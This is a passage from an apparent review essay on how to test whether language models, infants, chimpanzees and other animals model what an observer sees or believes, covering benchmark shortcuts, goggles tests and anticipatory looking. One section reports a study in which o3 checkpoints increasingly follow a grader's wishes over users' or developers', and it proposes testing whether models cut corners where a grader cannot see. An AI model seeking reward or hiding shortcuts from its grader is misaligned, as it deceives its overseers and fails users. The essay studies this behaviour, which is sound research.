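Lu and colleagues have doubts about what their models learned. They trained another set of models to reproduce the correct answers with no reasoning, and these scored about as well as the ones trained with reinforcement learning, including 86.5% on Hi-ToM for the long-input model. Reinforcement learning also made the smaller models write much less. The 1.5-billion-parameter model's responses became 88% shorter while its accuracy on Hi-ToM nearly doubled. Written reasoning is evidently unnecessary for these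 questions, but the models could still have had an observer model, because a network can track beliefs internally without writing them down.

GPT-4o-mini's accuracy on fourth-order questions rose from 30.5% to 77.3% when Lu and colleagues gave it the long-input model's reasoning with the final conclusions removed. But the remaining text may still have mentioned the right container, so GPT-4o-mini did not necessarily follow an argument about beliefs.

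### Fourth-order questions with simpler answers

A fourth-order question in a Hi-ToM story can be easier than it looks. In one story, five people are in a playroom with a tangerine. Olivia puts it in the blue pantry and leaves. Chloe leaves next and never returns, while the others come and go and move the tangerine several more times. The question is where Oliver thinks Chloe thinks Lily thinks Avery thinks the tangerine is. The answer is the blue pantry, which is also where Chloe thinks it is.

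*Beyond Belief Nesting* (You, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measures how common this is. The researchers build up the question one person at a time, starting with what Oliver thinks, then what Oliver thinks Chloe thinks, and so on. At each step they find the latest event that settles the answer. The question's effective order is the number of different events they find. In the example, Oliver's own belief depends on his last move of the tangerine, and the other three steps all depend on Olivia's first move, which everyone saw, so the effective order is two.

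Only three of Hi-ToM's 120 fourth-order questions have an effective order of four, and the average effective order is 2.07. In 85% of the 120 questions, the correct answer is also the object's real location or the answer to a shorter version of the question. This share rises with the order of the question, and so does the accuracy of the model Sarangi and Salam trained on the first three orders.

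| Order of question | Accuracy after training on orders 1 to 3 | Hi-ToM questions whose answer matches a simpler one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73.3% | 50.0% |
| 2 | 77.5% | 66.7% |
| 3 | 86.7% | 79.2% |
| 4 | 94.2% | 85.0% |

Four pairs of numbers are not enough to prove that the model used a shortcut, and even with one it would have had to choose the right simpler question. But a model that worked through the chain of beliefs should do worse on longer chains, as the untrained model generally did. Sarangi and Salam also trained a model on fourth-order questions alone. It reached 85.8% on those, while its accuracy on first-order questions fell from 65.8% to 35.0%. An agent that can follow a chain of four beliefs starting with Oliver's should also be able to say what Oliver thinks. The model more likely learned a rule that works for long questions in these templates.

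A longer question is therefore new in its wording but often requires no new inference. To fix this, You et al. wrote stories in which each step in the chain of beliefs depends on a different event. They tested four recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. When the models answered directly, average accuracy was 73.5% on first-order questions and 20.0% on fourth-order questions. GPT-6 Sol's accuracy fell from 92.0% to 32.5%. With reasoning switched on, average fourth-order accuracy was 60.5%.

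The low scores are poor evidence that the models lack an observer model, because people found the questions hard too. In a small pilot, human participants answered about 9% of the fourth- and fifth-order questions correctly, though they could not reread the stories. The scores with reasoning are better evidence that current models can follow long chains of belief, because a shared event can no longer determine several steps in the chain at once. Other shortcuts remain possible. You et al. point out that a model could sometimes succeed by naming an early location, because the deepest belief usually depends on one of the earliest events.

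### A network trained only on first-order beliefs

*Spontaneous High-Order Generalization in Neural Theory-of-Mind Networks* (Wang and Wang, 2025) avoided contamination by training a network from scratch. The network had 0.37 billion parameters and trained only on Sally–Anne stories with first-order questions, using more than a million stories in each of 12 versions of the experiment. It learned to answer these questions almost perfectly. It was then tested on second- and third-order questions, which were not in its training data.

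Guessing among the three containers would give 33% accuracy. The network scored between 56% and 79% on second-order questions and between 46% and 69% on third-order ones. Wang and Wang conclude that networks can progress from first-order to higher-order beliefs without acquiring other skills. They also note that accuracy fell more between the first and second orders than between the second and third, a pattern they compare with child development.

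Guessing is too weak a comparison, though, because the network could already identify what each character believed. It could answer a second-order question by ignoring one of the two names and giving the other character's belief. How often this shortcut succeeds depends on the study's rule for the correct answer. If Oliver was still in the room when Jack left, Oliver knows where Jack thinks the object is. Otherwise, Oliver assumes Jack agrees with him.

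Suppose a story has $n$ characters, and in $m$ pairs one of them saw the other leave. There are $n(n-1)$ possible second-order questions, and in all but $m$ of them the correct answer is the first person's own belief. In the remaining $m$, the two people's beliefs coincide by chance one time in three. Always answering for the first person therefore gives an accuracy of

$$1 - \frac{2}{3} \cdot \frac{m}{n(n-1)}$$

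The table compares the network with this rule and with the opposite one, which always answers for the second person.

| Characters | Pairs where one saw the other leave | Network | Always the first person's belief | Always the second person's belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 79% | 78% | 56% |
| 5 | 7 | 70% | 77% | 57% |
| 5 | 8 | 62% | 73% | 60% |
| 6 | 7 | 66% | 84% | 49% |
| 6 | 8 | 62% | 82% | 51% |
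| 6 | 9 | 56% | 80% | 53% |

The network beat the first rule only in the smallest stories, and by one percentage point. In the other five settings, a network that sometimes gave one person's belief and sometimes the other's could have got the same scores without representing what anyone thinks about anyone else. Adding a fourth container hardly changed the network's accuracy, which also fits choosing between two people's beliefs better than choosing partly at random among the containers.

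Larger networks did better, with accuracy on second- and third-order questions levelling off above 80% at about a billion parameters. For second-order questions, that is higher than the first rule achieves in most settings. This is more promising evidence of transfer, but the clearest test would be the questions where Oliver saw Jack leave and the two hold different beliefs, because the first rule gets all of these wrong.

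### When the model knows more than the character

In most false-belief stories, the reader knows where the object is and has to set this knowledge aside. Srishty, Sakkhi and colleagues (2026), in *OSCToM*, wanted models to practise on a related conflict, in which one character, whom they call the observer, knows one thing and believes that someone else thinks another. They used reinforcement learning to train a program to design such stories with lies, one-way mirrors and double bluffs, and had a larger language model write them up. They then trained the 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3.1 on 15,000 of the stories.

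De Haan and colleagues' main result is 76% on FANToM, compared with 0.2% for a model from the earlier ExploreToM project. The 0.2% comes from another paper, and the two figures were probably scored differently. Under FANToM's strictest rule, a model gets credit for a conversation only if it answers every question about it correctly, and de Haan and colleagues cite a score of zero for the much larger Llama 3.3.

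A fairer comparison is with the untrained Llama 3.1, which Srishty and colleagues tested themselves. However, they list that model as the base version, and they trained the instruction-following version.

| Benchmark | Llama 3.1 before this training | After training on conflict stories |
|---|---|---|
| ToMi | 64.3% | 79.5% |
| FANToM | 66.0% | 76.0% |
| BigToM | 86.0% | 89.8% |
| Hi-ToM | 67.8% | 65.3% |

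The ten-point gain on FANToM is interesting because FANToM's conversations look very different from the training stories, and because Sarangi and Salam found no such gain from training on other datasets. But Srishty and colleagues did not score questions involving the conflict separately, so the results don't show that the model got better at separating one view from another. It may have improved at following stories with many characters.

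A test described in the *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) separates a model's own knowledge from a character's belief. A character puts an object in a blue container and leaves, and someone moves it. In one condition, the model is told only that the object is now in another container. In the others, it is told which one. The model then estimates how likely the character is to look in each of four containers. The character's belief is the same in every condition, so if the estimates shift towards the object's true location when the model has been told it, the model's own knowledge has influenced its prediction.

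### Invented facts about a grader

In these studies the model answers questions about characters in a story. The observer could instead be one whose judgement affects the model itself, such as the grader, the person or program that decides its reward in reinforcement learning. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark et al., July 2026), from OpenAI and the evaluation organisation Apollo Research, tested how models respond to a grader's wishes.

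Researchers took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a single reinforcement-learning run that included no safety training. They taught each version that its grader wanted one thing and its users or developers wanted another, then tested whose wishes it followed. Later versions sided with the grader more often.

Inventing the facts makes for a better transfer test because a model can't have learned the right response to a preference that didn't exist during its earlier training. The probability $q$ that the training data contained the answer, which limited the likelihood ratio to $1/q$, should therefore be close to zero. If the model does what the grader supposedly wants, it must be using what it has just learned about the grader.

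But the facts were about what the grader rewards, not what it sees or knows. The model also learned them directly, rather than inferring them from the grader's position or past experience. The rule "find out what the grader rewards and do that" would produce the same choices, and it works equally well whether the grader sees everything or almost nothing.

The same method could test for an observer model if the invented facts were about what the observer can see. Researchers could teach one copy of a model that its grader reads only the final answer, and another copy that it reads the whole record of the work. If only the first copy cut corners where the final answer wouldn't reveal it, its behaviour would depend on a belief about what the grader can see. Researchers could then leave out what the grader sees and, for instance, teach the model how the grader's software works, so that it has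 to infer what the grader misses.

### Evidence from inside the model

Researchers can also examine which information a language model's answer depends on. *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (2025) is one of several recent studies that do this. You and colleagues did similar work on Google's Gemma 4 and Alibaba's Qwen3, two models whose internals are open to inspection, while the models answered questions about the new stories directly.

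The main method was to block the model from using one paragraph of the story and measure how much less probable its answer became. When the model had answered correctly, blocking the paragraph with the event that settles the whole question reduced the answer's log-probability by 12 to 17. A drop of 12 makes an answer about 160,000 times less probable. Blocking paragraphs that settle only the earlier steps of the chain had much smaller effects.

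This supports treating the models' correct answers as evidence of transfer. A model that had memorised the answer, or guessed it from the wording of the question, would not have needed that paragraph. The experiment also goes further than a decoder like that of Labash and colleagues, which showed that a network contained information but not that the network used it.

At the fourth order, 75% of Gemma's wrong answers and 50% of Qwen's were correct answers to a shorter version of the question. In those cases, the paragraph that settles the shorter question usually had the largest effect (81% of the time for Gemma and 90% for Qwen). The paragraph that settles the full question had little effect, so the models had stopped partway along the chain of beliefs.

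On Hi-ToM, a model that stops partway through a question often gets the right answer anyway. This weakens the fourth-order results of both reinforcement-learning studies, because their models could have answered many of those questions correctly using the evidence for a shorter one. Neither study examined the internals of its trained models, so this remains a suspicion. Running the paragraph test on those models would show whether reinforcement learning taught them to find the event that settles the whole question.

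A further experiment by You and colleagues suggests that the difficulty is partly bookkeeping. They asked models only to record who saw each event and who knew that others had seen it, and used an ordinary program to work out the nested beliefs. The four recent models averaged 70.3% accuracy on fourth-order questions with this method, compared with 39.3% when they were prompted to write out their own reasoning. On a sample of 90 questions, the program answered all of them correctly with perfect records and 73.1% correctly with the models' records. The models were therefore fairly good at recording who had seen what, but worse at using that information to answer long questions.

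None of this excludes the abstract rule. A model that follows "find the last event at which all these people were present" would rely on the same paragraph as one that represents each person's view, at least in stories where the people present at an event are the ones who see it. The paragraph test would be more informative in a story like the one about Adu's flower. If blocking the sentence that puts the flower in plain view did not change the model's answer, that answer would not depend on what Adu can see.

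## Experience projection: the logic of the goggles test

A goggles test hides whether the observer's line of sight is blocked, which the agent would need to know to apply the abstract rule about lines of sight. The agent first tries out two barriers that look alike from the outside except for an arbitrary mark, such as the colour of a rim, and finds that it can see through only one of them. Later it meets an observer using one of these barriers. If it acts as though the observer can see through the barrier only when it could do so itself, it seems to have used its own perception to work out what someone else can see. Whiten calls this experience projection.

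In *Great apes use self experience to anticipate*, Kano et al. (2019) trace the design to Heyes, who drew on several earlier suggestions and on a 1975 study of infants by M. S. Novey.

### Heyes's procedure

Heyes wrote her version for chimpanzees. It keeps the Knower and the Guesser from the 1990 experiment but replaces the bag with goggles.

1. **Pretraining.** Each chimpanzee learns to put two pairs of goggles over its eyes, one with a red rim and one with a blue rim. The red pair is opaque for half the animals and the blue pair for the other half. No chimpanzee ever sees anyone else wearing goggles.
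2. **Training.** As in 1990, the chimpanzee learns to search the container that the Knower points at, not the Guesser's.
3. **Transfer.** On occasional trials, both trainers stay in the room and put on goggles while the food goes in. The Knower's pair is see-through and the Guesser's is opaque. Rewards on these trials don't depend on what the chimpanzee chooses.

A chimpanzee that understands seeing should follow the trainer in the see-through goggles. One that looks for a clear line from eyes to food can only guess, because it can't see either trainer's eyes. As a check, Heyes would try to train other chimpanzees to tell opaque from see-through goggles with rims of the same colour, and they should fail if the rims are the only visible difference.

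Commentaries printed with the article pointed out other ways a chimpanzee could pass the test without inferring what the trainer can see. A trainer who can't see may grope or hesitate, and a chimpanzee might avoid advice from clumsy people. Purdy and Domjan proposed swapping the lenses on half the transfer trials while keeping the rims the same, so that the trainer the chimpanzee should think is blind can in fact see. A chimpanzee that feared the dark goggles might also avoid looking at anyone wearing that colour and choose the other trainer by default. If this happened, Heyes suggested replacing the goggles with viewing tubes and putting a kaleidoscope in the opaque tube so that the animals might enjoy looking into it.

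When researchers withhold useful feedback, an animal gets the same outcome whatever it does and may start repeating or alternating its choices, so perhaps only its first transfer trial is informative. Suppose eight chimpanzees each choose once between the two containers that the trainers indicate. At least seven must choose correctly for guessing to be an unlikely explanation, since guessing would produce that result only 3.5% of the time (9 chances in 256). Even if all eight modelled the observer and each had an 85% chance of choosing correctly, at least seven would do so only about two times in three.

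Heyes's alternative design measures how fast chimpanzees learn. In the final stage, the reliable trainer wears see-through goggles for one group and opaque goggles for the other. Both groups get rewards for following the reliable trainer, so feedback alone shouldn't make either group learn faster. Chimpanzees that know which goggles block sight should learn faster when the reliable trainer wears the see-through pair.

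In the original design, the unreliable trainer always pointed at an empty container. Gergely Csibra noticed that someone who is always wrong must know where the food is just as well as someone who is always right. A chimpanzee reasoning about knowledge might therefore conclude that the goggles made no difference to what a trainer knew. Heyes called this flaw a "howler" and had the unreliable trainer point at random instead. She also accepted Zentall's suggestion of extra groups that never wear the goggles. If these groups also learned one arrangement faster than the other, experience of wearing the goggles could not explain their difference in learning speed.

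### Buckets and visors

Povinelli and Vonk had raised the logical problem against other experiments, but thought that a test of this type could avoid it. In *Chimpanzee minds* (2003), they describe a simpler version. A chimpanzee puts a red bucket over its head and cannot see, then puts on a blue one and can. It then meets two people wearing the buckets and can beg from either. There is no need to train it to follow a Knower.

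They add two conditions: the cue must be arbitrary, and the agent must never have seen how others behave when it is present. Povinelli's earlier begging experiments show why both matter. The chimpanzees had tried out opaque buckets, blindfolds and cardboard screens for themselves, but even a preference for the person who could see them would have proved little, because they had had many chances to notice how people behave when something covers their eyes.

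The 2003 description doesn't explain how anyone sees out of the blue bucket. *Chimpanzee Theory of Mind* (Andrews, 2005) quotes a 2004 version in which both buckets have visors that look identical from the outside, but only one visor is see-through. The colour or shape of the bucket is then the only clue to what its wearer can see.

### The inference in five premises

The argument from success is much the same whether the barrier is a pair of goggles, a bucket or a screen:

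1. The agent learned what each barrier does only by using it. This removes rules it might have brought to the experiment, such as one about people in dark glasses.
2. Neither the outside of the barrier nor the movements of the person using it reveal whether that person can see. This removes rules about visible eyes and about clumsiness.
3. The agent has never watched anyone else act behind either barrier. This removes a learned link between the mark and other people's behaviour, such as "people in red rims give bad advice".
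4. The test gives no feedback that favours one choice. This removes the possibility that the agent learned a new rule during the test, as the chimpanzees may have done with the bag.
5. The agent's behaviour towards the observer depends on what the barrier did to its own view. Animals that found the red pair dark avoid the trainer in red, and the others avoid the trainer in blue. This removes guessing and a fixed preference for one colour.

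If all five hold, the agent has applied something from its own experience to the observer. What it applied might still be a dislike of the dark pair's colour, since that dislike would also depend on which pair was opaque for that animal. The kaleidoscope is meant to address this possibility.

In the version that measures learning speed, the agent does get feedback. The comparison between groups then does the work of the fourth premise.

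Passing the goggles test would also not show that the agent understands belief. In another commentary, Virginia Slaughter and Linda Mealey compared the test to a level 1 perspective-taking task. Heyes agreed that it tested only whether chimpanzees understand that sight connects a person to an object. She thought that showing this would still be an advance, because earlier experiments had shown at most that chimpanzees respond to where others look.

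### Why failure leaves the question open

An agent might model its observer without drawing on its own experience. Whiten (1998), in *Triangulation, intervening variables, and experience projection*, makes this point while calling the goggles test "an excellent test" of experience projection. A chimpanzee could have an intervening variable that depends only on familiar cues, such as whether the observer was present or faced the food. Such a chimpanzee could use none of these cues if the goggles hid the observer's eyes and differed only in colour, so it would guess, even though it models observers well in ordinary life.

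A failure therefore counts only against experience projection in this task, and the agent may still have an observer model. Csibra raised a related objection, that chimpanzees might attribute mental states to others but not to themselves. Heyes thought this possible in principle but implausible, since people apparently apply such concepts to both. Her answer doesn't refute Whiten's point, because an agent could represent its own sight and other people's sight and still not connect a pair of goggles it once wore with the pair on someone else's face.

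Heyes reports that in a pilot study by Deepthi Kamawar and David Olson, many children who passed other tests of theory of mind failed a goggles test. The observers were stuffed toys, which may have made the task harder, and the children had to remember which colour went with which effect. Heyes concluded that the test was too likely to miss an ability the agent had, and recommended letting the agent try both pairs of goggles again shortly before the transfer trials.

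She also proposed a control task with the same structure that didn't require reasoning about minds. Chimpanzees would first learn to follow whichever trainer held the key to a locked food box. Separately, they would discover for themselves that a can opener opens a tin and a brush doesn't. Then the tin would replace the box, and they would choose between a trainer with the can opener and a trainer with the brush. Chimpanzees that passed this task but failed with the goggles could evidently apply their own discovery to a choice between trainers. Their failure with the goggles would be better evidence of a specific difficulty in reasoning about sight, though it still wouldn't exclude the kind of observer model that Whiten describes.

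### A rule that covers oneself and others alike

The five premises exclude rules that the agent learned by watching others, but it could also pass the test using a rule it learned by watching itself.

In Andrews's example, a chimpanzee wearing the opaque bucket bumps into things and can't grab what it wants, but in the see-through bucket it manages as usual. It concludes that anyone wearing the opaque bucket can't do things, so it begs from the person in the see-through one, because only someone who can do things will hand over food. The chimpanzee has generalised from its own case without thinking about sight. Andrews compares this to eating a poisonous berry alone, falling ill and expecting the berry to make others ill too, which doesn't require any concept of a mental state.

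A narrower rule can fit the experience better, for instance "whoever wears the red rim does nothing about distant objects". It applies equally to oneself and others, so the agent doesn't have to project anything from its own mind onto someone else's. The learning-speed design doesn't exclude this rule either, because a chimpanzee that expects little from anyone in opaque goggles should be slow to learn that the trainer wearing them is the reliable one.

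Vonk replied, in correspondence that Andrews reports, that the opaque bucket doesn't restrict a chimpanzee's movements, so there's no reason to think the chimpanzee would learn anything about what it can and can't do. Andrews answered with a dilemma. If the bucket stops the chimpanzee from doing some of what it normally does, the chimpanzee can learn the rule. If the bucket doesn't, the chimpanzee has no reason to think a person in the opaque bucket can't give it food, so even a chimpanzee with a concept of seeing would have no reason to prefer the other person.

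The second half of the dilemma doesn't follow, because a chimpanzee needn't learn from the bucket why sight matters to begging. It may have known for years that people who aren't looking don't respond to a gesture, in which case the bucket only has to teach it which colour of bucket stops people from looking. An experimenter could therefore let the chimpanzee wear the buckets while sitting still, with nothing to reach for or bump into. This would make a rule about getting things done much harder to learn and would still give an agent with an observer model what it needs.

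But a chimpanzee could still pass the test by using a better rule. Lurz has described how an animal could sort barriers into opaque and transparent without thinking about anyone's sight. If the animal remembers that an object is behind a barrier but doesn't see it there, it classes the barrier as opaque, and if it does see the object, as transparent. A chimpanzee that puts on the red goggles and can no longer see a banana could class the goggles with walls and closed doors, then apply the old rule about unobstructed lines to a trainer wearing them. It would have used its own perception to classify the goggles, but it would represent only a blocked line, not what the trainer sees.

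### Separating sight from getting things done

Andrews proposed giving chimpanzees something to explain instead of asking them for predictions. A chimpanzee learns that a certain bucket is see-through. The experimenter then secretly replaces it with an opaque one that looks the same, and another chimpanzee puts it on and behaves oddly. If the first chimpanzee inspects the bucket, it may be wondering whether the other could see. Andrews concedes that it may equally be looking for something physically wrong with the bucket. No single response counts as passing, either, so this design is weaker than the test it was meant to improve.

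Heyes's procedure would be a stronger test if both trainers took off their goggles before pointing. Both could then see equally well, so a rule about what people can do with the goggles on would give the agent no reason to prefer either trainer. An agent that understands seeing should still follow the one who wore the see-through pair while the food was being hidden. The agent must not have had the chance to learn a rule about wearing goggles during hiding, for example by wearing the opaque pair while someone hid food and then searching in the wrong place. Heyes was reluctant to let chimpanzees search for food through the goggles during pretraining because she thought it might increase their dislike of the opaque pair. Avoiding such searches would also help here.

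Kano and colleagues designed a test that better separates judging what an actor saw from following a rule about what actors do behind a barrier. The actor goes behind a barrier that some apes have experienced as opaque and others as see-through. While the actor is there, an object moves from one place to another and then disappears. The experimenters record where the ape looks in anticipation of the actor's search. The rule that nothing gets done behind the barrier doesn't predict any particular place. An ape that thinks the actor missed the move should look at the object's old location. The ape can't just look towards the object, because it is gone. The results are covered with the other experiments on apes.

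This excludes the rule about getting things done, but not the rule about unobstructed lines. An ape that has classed the barrier with walls could also expect the actor to go to the old location, because that is the last place where the actor faced the object with nothing opaque in between.

### Changing how things look

Lurz argued in 2011 that no experiment could distinguish an animal that attributes simple seeing from one that follows a rule about lines of gaze. To get around this, he proposed testing whether animals understand how things look to others, as in his example of the yellow banana behind a red barrier. He and Carla Krachun designed an experiment that they said could overcome the logical problem "in principle and in practice". In *Povinelli's Problem and Introspection*, Roche describes the procedure and a difficulty with it.

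A chimpanzee and a human competitor take grapes from two containers. In the early trials the containers are ordinary, and the chimpanzee learns that the competitor always takes the larger grape when choosing first. In the test, the chimpanzee watches the larger grape go into a container that makes it look small and the smaller grape go into one that makes it look large. The competitor arrives afterwards. The chimpanzee chooses first on some trials and the competitor on others. When the competitor chooses first, the experimenter records which container the chimpanzee looks at in anticipation.

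A chimpanzee that isn't fooled should take the truly larger grape for itself. If it also understands how the grapes look to the competitor, it should expect the competitor to go for the smaller one. Lurz and Krachun argued that a chimpanzee relying on a behaviour rule would choose and look at the same container, because it would use its own opinion about which grape is larger both to make its choice and to predict the competitor's.

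Roche found a rule that gives the mixed pattern. In the early trials, the competitor always took the larger grape, which was also the one that looked larger to the chimpanzee. A chimpanzee that can distinguish how things look to it from how they are could learn "the competitor takes whatever looks larger to me". With the distorting containers, it would then take the truly larger grape and expect the competitor to take the other, without needing to know about any view but its own.

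In the goggles test, an agent may likewise notice "I saw nothing with the red rims on" and use this to predict what a trainer in red rims will do, without attributing any lack of sight to the trainer. Roche leaves open whether this counts as behaviour reading, because the agent draws on knowledge of its own mind, but either way it doesn't represent the observer's mind.

One reply is that knowing one's own mental states and knowing other people's may be a single ability. The philosopher Peter Carruthers has argued that introspection is roughly mindreading turned on oneself. If he is right, an agent that knows it sees nothing already has the concept it needs to think about what others see. Roche answers that many researchers think the abilities are separate. Lurz and Krachun can't easily use Carruthers's argument, because on their theory chimpanzees first learned to notice how things looked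 to themselves and only later used this to predict others, and the test has to exclude animals at the earlier stage.

Roche considers two amendments. In one, the competitor watches the grapes go into the containers and so knows their true sizes. A chimpanzee that follows the rule should still look at the grape that appears larger, while one that understands the competitor should look at the other. This separates the explanations, but a chimpanzee that understood appearances but not beliefs would fail, because it would need to understand that the competitor disbelieves what it sees. In the other, a panel blocks the competitor's view but not the chimpanzee's. This doesn't help, because the chimpanzee could also have learned that nobody chooses sensibly without a clear line to the options.

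*Experience-Projection Methods in Theory-of-Mind Research* (2019), Lurz and Krachun's later assessment of the method's limits and strengths, is more guarded than their claim for the grape experiment. They conclude that experience projection "may be capable" of deciding between theory of mind and behaviour reading. The caution is justified, because what a test excludes depends on what the agent has to predict:

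| Task | "Nothing gets done" rule | Line-of-sight rule, with barriers sorted by own experience | Projection of sight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beg from one of two people wearing buckets | Choose the see-through bucket | Choose the see-through bucket | Choose the see-through bucket |
| Follow one of two trainers who took off their goggles before pointing | No preference | Follow the one who wore the see-through pair | Follow the one who wore the see-through pair |
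| Anticipate a search after an object moved while the actor was behind an opaque barrier | No particular place | The old place | The old place |
| Anticipate which grape a competitor takes from distorting containers | The truly larger grape | The truly larger grape | The grape that looks larger |

Only the last task separates all the rules in the table from projection of sight, but Roche's rule passes it because the chimpanzee and the competitor get the same misleading view. An experimenter could give them different views by using containers that distort only from the competitor's side. The chimpanzee would first look into them from that side, with objects other than grapes and nobody else present, and then sit on the other side, where the grapes appear at their true sizes. Roche's rule, "The competitor takes whatever looks larger to me," would now make the chimpanzee look at the truly larger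 grape, while projection of sight would make it look at the smaller one. The competitor never learns the true sizes, so the chimpanzee doesn't need to attribute a belief that contradicts appearances.

This closes the gap for Roche's rule as he states it. A sceptic can amend the rule to "the competitor takes whatever would look larger to me from over there", but to follow it the chimpanzee has to work out a view it doesn't currently have and link that view to the competitor's position. If the chimpanzee also used the resulting state to decide when to hide food and when to follow or ignore the competitor, the state would represent what the competitor sees in every way that matters to the definition of an observer model. Someone who requires the chimpanzee to think of the view as belonging to another mind could still decline to call the state an observer model, but it's hard to see what further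 choice by the chimpanzee would persuade them.

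## Experience-projection results in infants, apes, ravens and dogs

Researchers have mostly run goggles tests with blindfolds, masks, screens, peepholes and other equipment simpler than distorting containers. Infants, apes and ravens have passed some versions, while dogs have failed two.

### Infants and blindfolds

Meltzoff and Brooks (2008), in *Self-Experience as a Mechanism for Learning About Others*, measured gaze following, which is looking where someone else has turned to look. At 12 months, infants follow a blindfolded adult's head turns as if the blindfold made no difference, but at 18 months they don't. Meltzoff and Brooks tried to reverse the behavior at each age by letting infants experience how a cloth affected their own view.

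The 96 younger infants formed three equal groups. For one group, an experimenter spent about seven minutes raising a black cloth between the infant's eyes and various toys. A second group played the same game with a cloth with a window cut in it. The third only handled the cloth as it lay on the table. The experimenter then pulled an opaque cloth over her own eyes and turned her head towards one of two toys, four times in all. On each trial, an infant scored 1 for looking first at that toy, −1 for looking first at the other toy and 0 for looking at neither. Total scores averaged 0.12 in the opaque-cloth group, 0.69 in the window group and 0.56 in the group that only handled the cloth.

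For 72 older infants, the team made a trick cloth that looked opaque on a black table but was see-through close to the eyes. Infants who had played with the trick cloth averaged 1.04, significantly higher than those who had played with the opaque cloth (0.12) and those in the handling-only group (0.33).

The experiment with older infants comes close to meeting every requirement of a goggles test. The two cloths looked alike, and the infants had never seen anyone try to do anything while wearing either. The experimenter wore the opaque cloth for all three groups, so her movements gave no clue to which cloth an infant had tried. The experiment with younger infants is weaker because the cloth with a window looked different from the one she wore, so infants who played with it learned nothing about hers.

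Meltzoff and Brooks offer three accounts of what the infants carried over. They may have projected their own experience of seeing or not seeing onto the adult. They may have learned a property of the cloth, such as "unable to be seen through". Or they may have learned how a viewer, a barrier and an object must line up for the viewer to see the object, which applies equally to themselves and to others. Meltzoff and Brooks think this last account has special merit, and it is very close to the line-of-sight rule that sorts barriers by one's own experience. The infants could also have learned a rule about getting things done, that nothing happens to toys while the cloth is up, since many who played with the opaque cloth lowered it before reaching for the toy.

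### Anticipatory looking

In 2011, Atsushi Senju and colleagues used trick blindfolds to test whether 18-month-olds would predict that someone would search in the wrong place. Eighteen infants tried an opaque blindfold and 18 tried a see-through one. All of them then watched the same video, in which a puppet put a toy in one of two boxes, an actor put on a blindfold, and the puppet took the toy away. When the actor removed the blindfold, two windows lit up to signal that she was about to reach through one. In the opaque group, 14 infants looked first at the window by the box where she had last seen the toy, compared with six in the see-through group (p = 0.018). *A Brain-Inspired Model of Theory of Mind* later adapted the task for a robot.

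Heyes proposed an explanation that involves only the infants' own attention. Infants who had seen through the trick blindfold might have found the actor's blindfold less distracting, and so been more likely to notice the puppet removing the toy. Infants in the opaque group might have missed the removal and looked at the box where they themselves thought the toy was. The result doesn't rule this out, because the box where the actor last saw the toy was also the last box to hold it.

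There is also some doubt about the measure, anticipatory looking. Researchers treat an infant's look toward the place where someone is about to act as a sign of what the infant expects. *A two-lab direct replication attempt of Southgate, Senju and Csibra (2007)* (Kampis, Kármán and colleagues, 2021) repeated the experiment that Senju's team had built on, in which the actor turns away instead of wearing a blindfold. Kampis's team, which included two of the original researchers, tested 160 two-year-olds in Copenhagen and Budapest and got usable data from 90.

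Before the false-belief trial, the children saw the actor watch a ball go into a box. Only 49 of the 90 (54%) looked ahead to the correct window, compared with 65% in the original study. When the actor had a false belief, 22 of these 49 children looked first to the correct side, which is no better than chance. The children tended to look longer at the window above the last box to hold the ball, whether or not the actor had seen the ball go there. Kampis and colleagues conclude that the task doesn't reliably lead two-year-olds to predict an action, so it can't show whether they understand false beliefs.

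This weakens the 2011 result but doesn't refute it. Infants who weren't predicting anything should have looked the same way after either blindfold, so the difference between the groups still needs an explanation. With 18 infants in each group, it could be due to chance, and only repeating the experiment with blindfolds would test this directly. The gaze-following results don't depend on anticipatory looking.

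### Chimpanzees with masks and boxes

Povinelli's group tried the bucket version on chimpanzees, using opaque and see-through visors. According to *The goggles experiment* (Karg, Schmelz and colleagues, 2015), the chimpanzees did not prefer to beg from the person who could see them.

Karg and colleagues then adapted the infant experiment for 25 chimpanzees at a sanctuary in Uganda. They made masks shaped like hand mirrors, some opaque and some fitted with fly screen that a chimpanzee could see through when looking straight at it. Each chimpanzee spent eight minutes finding out whether it could see through one mask. It then watched an experimenter hold up a mask of the same colour and turn towards one of two toys. The next day, it repeated the procedure with the other kind of mask. The experimenter's mask was always opaque, so she behaved the same way in both conditions.

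The chimpanzees looked at the correct toy on about 60% of trials, whichever mask they had tried (P = 0.913). In an earlier experiment, chimpanzees had followed an experimenter's gaze about 60% of the time through a window and 30% of the time when an opaque barrier blocked the view. The sanctuary chimpanzees therefore treated both masks like a window. Karg and colleagues suggest that following a head turn may be quick and automatic for chimpanzees, since a glance takes almost no effort and might reveal a snake.

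The result is less clear in the first four trials, the number each infant had. Chimpanzees averaged 1.69 after the see-through mask and 1.00 after the opaque one. This difference of 0.69 is in the predicted direction and not far below the older infants' 0.92, but it was not significant with 12 or 13 animals in each group (P = 0.32). The full set of trials is better evidence that the masks made little difference.

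A second experiment gave the chimpanzees a reason to care about what the experimenter could see. She sat between two boxes of food and pulled the food away if she saw a hand reach in. Each box had a lid that was transparent, opaque or made of several layers of fly screen. The chimpanzees could see through the screen when the lids were propped open, but once the lids were closed it looked opaque from their side, although the experimenter could still see through it. A green frame around either the screen or the opaque lid helped them tell the two apart.

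The 18 chimpanzees chose the opaque box on about 56% of trials, whether the other lid was transparent or a screen. They showed no preference when the experimenter had left the room. The difference between the screen trials and the trials without her was significant (P = 0.010), but the effect was small. If a chimpanzee chose the opaque box whenever it used what it had learned, and guessed otherwise, a rate of 56% would mean that it used what it had learned on about one trial in eight.

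The design left two other explanations possible. The chimpanzees kept the food when they reached into the opaque box and lost it when they reached under the screen, so they could have learned which lid to choose during the test. Karg and colleagues found no improvement between sessions or between the first and last trials, but a gradual rise is hard to detect when the preference amounts to only one or two extra choices in 24. The chimpanzees could also have liked the opaque lid better than the screen. The control trials, run without the experimenter, couldn't rule this out because they always paired the opaque lid with the transparent one.

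Karg and colleagues argue that even a line-of-sight rule might require a chimpanzee to imagine the closed screen from the experimenter's side, because the screen looked opaque from the chimpanzee's side. That would be close to level 2 perspective taking. But the chimpanzee could instead remember that the lid with the green frame was "the see-through one" and ignore how it currently looked. It would still be using its own earlier experience, without having to work out anyone else's view.

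### An eye-tracking test for apes

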